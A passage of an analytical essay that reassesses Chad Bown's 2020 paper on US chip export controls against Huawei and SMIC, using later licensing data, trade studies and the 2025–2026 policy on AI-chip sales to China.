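The limits on SMIC were a good deal looser than those on Huawei, though Bown describes them as "similar". The bureau would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and would consider everything else case by case. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers are more advanced.) On a plain reading, a machine that could make both 28-nanometre and 10-nanometre chips was not uniquely required for 10-nanometre chips. The bureau also did not extend Huawei's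 version of the FDPR to SMIC.

SMIC mostly made older chips at the time. A Commerce official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) called the restriction a "forward-looking technology redline". The restriction was meant to keep SMIC from advancing while still allowing American companies to supply its existing business.

### What the licences allowed

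Bown says little about licensing, which makes the controls look more absolute than they were. Commerce began approving some sales to Huawei in November 2019 (Leonard and Bass 2019, *Microsoft Among Companies Granted U.S. License to Sell Software to Huawei*). The August 2020 rule then formally relaxed the review policy for foreign-made items that could support only telecoms equipment and devices below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. The bureau would consider applications for these items case by case.

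Intel received a licence in September 2020, and Qualcomm received one for 4G phone chips in November. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Qualcomm receives US government permission to sell 4G chips to Huawei* expected the Qualcomm licence to have limited impact, because consumers were moving to 5G phones.

Commerce approved most applications to supply Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. It granted Huawei's suppliers 113 licences worth $61 billion, approving 69 percent of applications, and SMIC's suppliers 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion, approving more than 90 percent. These values are the most that suppliers were allowed to sell, and actual sales may have been much lower.

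The licences partly address Bown's complaint that the controls were too broad, since they let American firms sell Huawei some phone chips. But the bureau distinguished between 4G and 5G, while Bown's objection concerned the difference between phones and base stations. Licence applications for 5G phone chips still faced a presumption of denial, even if the chips posed no threat to anyone's network. Commerce could also easily withdraw its approvals, and in May 2024 it revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei.

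### The rules since 2022

In February 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) brought its foreign direct product rules together in one section of the regulations. On 7 October that year it went beyond listed companies and applied controls to China as a whole. Exporters needed licences to send China the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence, or to send equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. New versions of the foreign direct product rules extended the controls to certain advanced chips made abroad. The bureau also restricted the help that American citizens and residents could give to advanced Chinese factories, even when no American product was involved.

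Washington widened the chip limits in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed products that fell just outside them. In December 2024 it added 140 entities to the Entity List and extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to chipmaking machines built in other countries, with no minimum American content for some of them. It exempted machines exported from Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own export controls. This combined the FDPR with the kind of allied cooperation that Bown had recommended in 2020.

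The framework remains in place in late 2026, although Washington has reopened sales of some AI chips to China. Under current guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security still applies its 2020 licensing policy to Huawei, reviewing applications case by case for items below the 5G level and applying a presumption of denial to everything else. Foreign chipmakers also depend more on American permission to run their plants in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had standing authorisations to bring American equipment into those plants, but Commerce replaced the authorisations with annual licences for 2026.

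## How the paper has been cited and how its open questions have fared

On 14 October 2026, the economics index RePEc listed 38 separate works that cite Bown's paper, two of them by Bown himself. RePEc has limited coverage of law and political science, so the total number of citing works is probably higher.

The list of works citing the paper is a poor guide to its influence. Some are about herding in cryptocurrency markets, China's grain trade and the prices of clean-energy metals, and probably cite this history of chip policy only as a reference for the trade war. Others are closer to its subject, such as Jan Ruck's 2026 article on European chip policy and Piyush Akimitsu's 2026 paper on chokepoints in AI supply chains.

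Even researchers who study Bown's questions may make little use of his paper. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, test whether China turned to other suppliers, but they cite Bown in only one sentence, for the policy timeline. Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, cite him for facts about the industry and about a dispute between Japan and South Korea. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, covers many of the same topics without citing him.

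Bown continued this work himself in "The Missing Chips", published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2021, where he argued that American trade policy had contributed to that year's chip shortage, partly because the threat of export controls led Chinese companies to stockpile. His 2024 survey with Dan Wang moved beyond the trade war to industrial policy, covering tariffs, export controls, investment screening and antitrust decisions alongside the subsidies that the United States, China, Europe and others were by then paying to chipmakers. In 2020 Bown had seen only the start of this, in a defence bill that Congress had passed but not yet funded.

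### Would Huawei survive?

Huawei's annual reports list revenue of 891 billion yuan in 2020, 637 billion in 2021 and 862 billion in 2024. Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, link the 2021 drop to the August 2020 rule on foreign-made chips, which hurt Huawei despite its stockpile.

The controls did most harm to the Huawei business that Bown thought least dangerous. Consumer revenue, mostly from phones, halved in 2021, partly because the company had sold its Honor phone brand. Revenue from telecoms operators fell by only about 7 percent, and Huawei was still the world's largest seller of telecoms equipment in 2024. The controls did help keep Huawei out of some Western networks. Britain banned its equipment from 5G in July 2020 because the American rule of that May had made the company's chip supply unreliable.

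Huawei does not publish figures for its chip output. TSMC stopped making Huawei's processors in September 2020, and three years later Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had a reason to favour a low estimate, because it made the controls look effective.

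### Did buyers turn away from American suppliers?

Bown asked how quickly chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and China could "design out" American machines and software, and at what cost. Part of this can be answered from trade statistics, which show whether China bought more from other countries.

Bonnet and colleagues use monthly export data from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They study four rounds of American export controls that applied to China as a whole, from June 2020 to November 2023, excluding listings of individual companies such as Huawei. For each round, they compare exports of the controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China.

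They find that American exports of controlled chips to China fell by about 21 percent, although this estimate is only weakly significant. American equipment exports did not change significantly. Equipment exports from the other economies rose by 66 percent on average, or about $11 billion a year. The European Union's rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent.

Hayakawa's study, published in a journal in 2026, reached different results on equipment. The 2024 version uses monthly exports from 36 countries between January 2018 and September 2023. After the October 2022 controls, American equipment exports to China fell by 63 percent. Japanese exports did not change significantly, and Dutch exports fell only in an analysis that treats the spring of 2023 separately.

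| | Bonnet and colleagues | Hayakawa |
|---|---|---|
| Data end | August 2024 | September 2023 |
| Controlled equipment | Five product codes | One product code |
| US equipment exports to China | No significant change | Down 63% after October 2022 |
| Other countries' equipment exports to China | Up 66% on average | Netherlands down, Japan unchanged |

Much of the conflict comes from the spring of 2023, when Chinese companies rushed to buy equipment before the Dutch and Japanese governments imposed their own export restrictions. Hayakawa's estimates imply that Dutch exports were 61 percent lower after October 2022, then almost quadrupled from April 2023. Combining the two effects (0.39 × 3.85 ≈ 1.5) puts Dutch exports that spring roughly 50 percent above their level just before the October controls. Bonnet and colleagues have another year of data and do not separate out the rush. They also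 find that the rise in equipment exports was small at first and grew after about eight months, shortly before Hayakawa's data end.

The studies also differ in how they account for Chinese demand. Hayakawa removes any change in China's demand for a product that affects all its suppliers equally, so the results measure each country's exports relative to the others'. If European and Japanese sales rise sharply while American sales stay flat, American exports appear to fall. Bonnet and colleagues cannot remove Chinese demand as completely, because the American controls affect every supplier of a given product to China at the same time. When they control for demand across broader groups of products, their 66 percent estimate drops to about 37 percent.

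China bought far more European and Japanese equipment in 2023 and 2024, but 66 percent probably overstates the effect of the American controls, because Beijing was also subsidising new chip factories and buyers expected the Dutch and Japanese restrictions. Either way, the increase supports the equipment makers' fear in 2020 that foreign rivals would gain from controls on American tools. It does not show that TSMC or Samsung replaced American machines in their own factories, which was a large part of Bown's question, and neither study follows those purchases.

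Studies of South Korean chip exports largely agree about 2022 but not about 2020. Hayakawa finds that Korean exports of memory chips to China fell by 39 percent after Washington tightened the Huawei rule in August 2020, and by a further 31 percent after October 2022. Kim and Cho, who use more detailed Korean product codes, find a fall of 32 percent after October 2022 but no significant effect from the 2020 rule. Korea had a lot to lose, because about 72 percent of its memory exports went to China and Hong Kong in 2022.

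Hayakawa finds no significant change in Taiwan's main category of chip exports to China, while Bonnet and colleagues find that Taiwan's exports of controlled chips fell by about 26 percent. The two studies cover different groups of chips and different periods, so both could be right.

Some companies also shifted sales away from China. *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations on Japanese Suppliers’ Exports* (Hayakawa and Ito 2025) compares Huawei's main Japanese suppliers with other Japanese firms in the same industries. The suppliers cut their exports to China in 2020, then sold more at home and elsewhere in Asia. The shift was largest among those that spent heavily on research, which suggests they were reducing their exposure to future American rules.

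### What did the controls cost American firms?

Bown worried that lost Chinese sales would leave American chipmakers with less money for research. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. According to a summary by Bonnet and colleagues, these suppliers became more likely to end their relationships with those customers, and their profits, employment and market value fell. The 2024 version of the study, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the loss in market value at $130 billion. That figure covers suppliers in many industries and reflects investors' expectations rather than sales already lost.

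According to the same summary, a 2024 article in *The World Economy* by Sajid Anwar and colleagues found that American suppliers of the restricted products innovated less, while blacklisted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports innovated more. This is close to what Bown feared. But innovation studies usually count patents or research spending, and neither shows whether a Chinese company can replace the chip or machine it has lost.

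Bonnet and colleagues also convert the fall in American chip exports into an equivalent export tax. They assume that a 1 percent tax cuts exports by 5 percent, so a fall of 21.6 percent corresponds to a tax of about 4.3 percent. This figure is an average over product codes that mix restricted chips with ordinary ones, so it greatly understates the effect on a company whose best product Washington has banned.

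### Did Japan's controls on South Korea bite?

In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide. Japanese exporters could previously use one licence for many shipments, but now had to apply for each contract separately. Japan said South Korea had failed to prevent the resale of sensitive goods. The two countries were also in a dispute over compensation for wartime labour.

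Bown wrote that Japan "did not ultimately curtail" the Korean industry's access to the three chemicals under its export controls. This is wrong for hydrogen fluoride. Makioka and Zhang compare Japan's exports of the chemicals to South Korea with its exports of other products and to other countries, up to May 2021. They find that hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 88 percent in value and more than 97 percent in quantity, and were still far down in 2021. Exports of the other two chemicals did not fall. The controls covered only some types of these two, and in December 2019 Japan again allowed long-term licences for some photoresist sales.

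Still, Bown was right that the Korean chip industry would survive. Korean companies bought more from Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and Makioka and Zhang find that they also produced more at home. Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States nearly doubled, and some of that may have gone on to South Korea.

One of Bown's figures on the dispute is far too high, and Makioka and Zhang repeat it. Citing a Korean estimate, he wrote that the three chemicals from Japan made up 12.6 percent of South Korea's global imports. Makioka and Zhang's own tables put these purchases at about $509 million in 2018, less than 0.1 percent of the country's total imports of more than $500 billion. They also repeat his claim that Japan supplied over 90 percent of South Korea's imports of two of the chemicals, but in their tables Japan's share is 88 percent for photoresist, 32 percent for hydrogen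 fluoride and 21 percent for polyimide. This second discrepancy may arise because the customs codes cover more than the specialised grades chipmakers use. The small value of the trade supports Bown's main point that a large industry can depend on a cheap input.

Bown saw South Korea's response as an early case of designing out a supplier, but the evidence suggests that it took less invention than the phrase implies. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) find that Korean firms able to make the restricted materials expanded capacity and sold more but did not spend more on research, and they find no evidence that the government's subsidies for local production raised research spending. The firms seem to have already been able to make much of what was needed, so their experience is a poor guide to how long it would take to replace an advanced lithography machine, which only one company in the world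 can build.

### Would it have been wiser to sell China chips but not tools?

Bown ended by suggesting that the United States could have let its companies sell China all but the most sophisticated chips, while restricting the machines and design software that Chinese firms needed to make their own. American chipmakers would have kept the profits that pay for research, and Chinese manufacturers would have struggled to catch up. He asked whether such a policy could last but did not answer.

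Washington moved partly in this direction in 2025. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier limits, then reversed the decision in July. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department set out rules for case-by-case approval in January 2026. Nvidia's newest chips and the most advanced chipmaking equipment remained off limits.

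U.S. policy does not fully match Bown's proposal. He would have kept design software restricted, but Washington lifted its May 2025 restrictions after about a month, during trade talks. The government's 25 percent share also takes some of the money that, by Bown's reasoning, would have gone into research.

Supporters of the sales make much the same argument as Bown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chips out of China would give the market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to improve its own chips. Opponents, including John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, replied that the chips would help China build more capable AI, including for its military.

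The opponents are right that AI chips raise a problem Bown's proposal did not have to address. A phone chip sold to Huawei in 2020 posed little danger in itself, but an AI chip can add directly to the capability Washington wants to limit, so the revenue from selling it has to be weighed against what the buyer can do with it. Huang's argument is strongest for chips Huawei can already match in quantity as well as quality, but if Kessler's estimate was even roughly right, Huawei could not make nearly enough in 2025.

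The policy also depends on China's willingness to buy foreign chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, and a government that wants its own chip industry has good reason to limit such purchases even when foreign chips are better. The policy also requires cooperation from other countries that make chipmaking tools. The surge in European and Japanese equipment sales shows how much China could still buy when American controls went further than allied ones. Dutch and Japanese restrictions have since made this part of Bown's plan more practical, but the growing importance of AI has made selling chips to China riskier.
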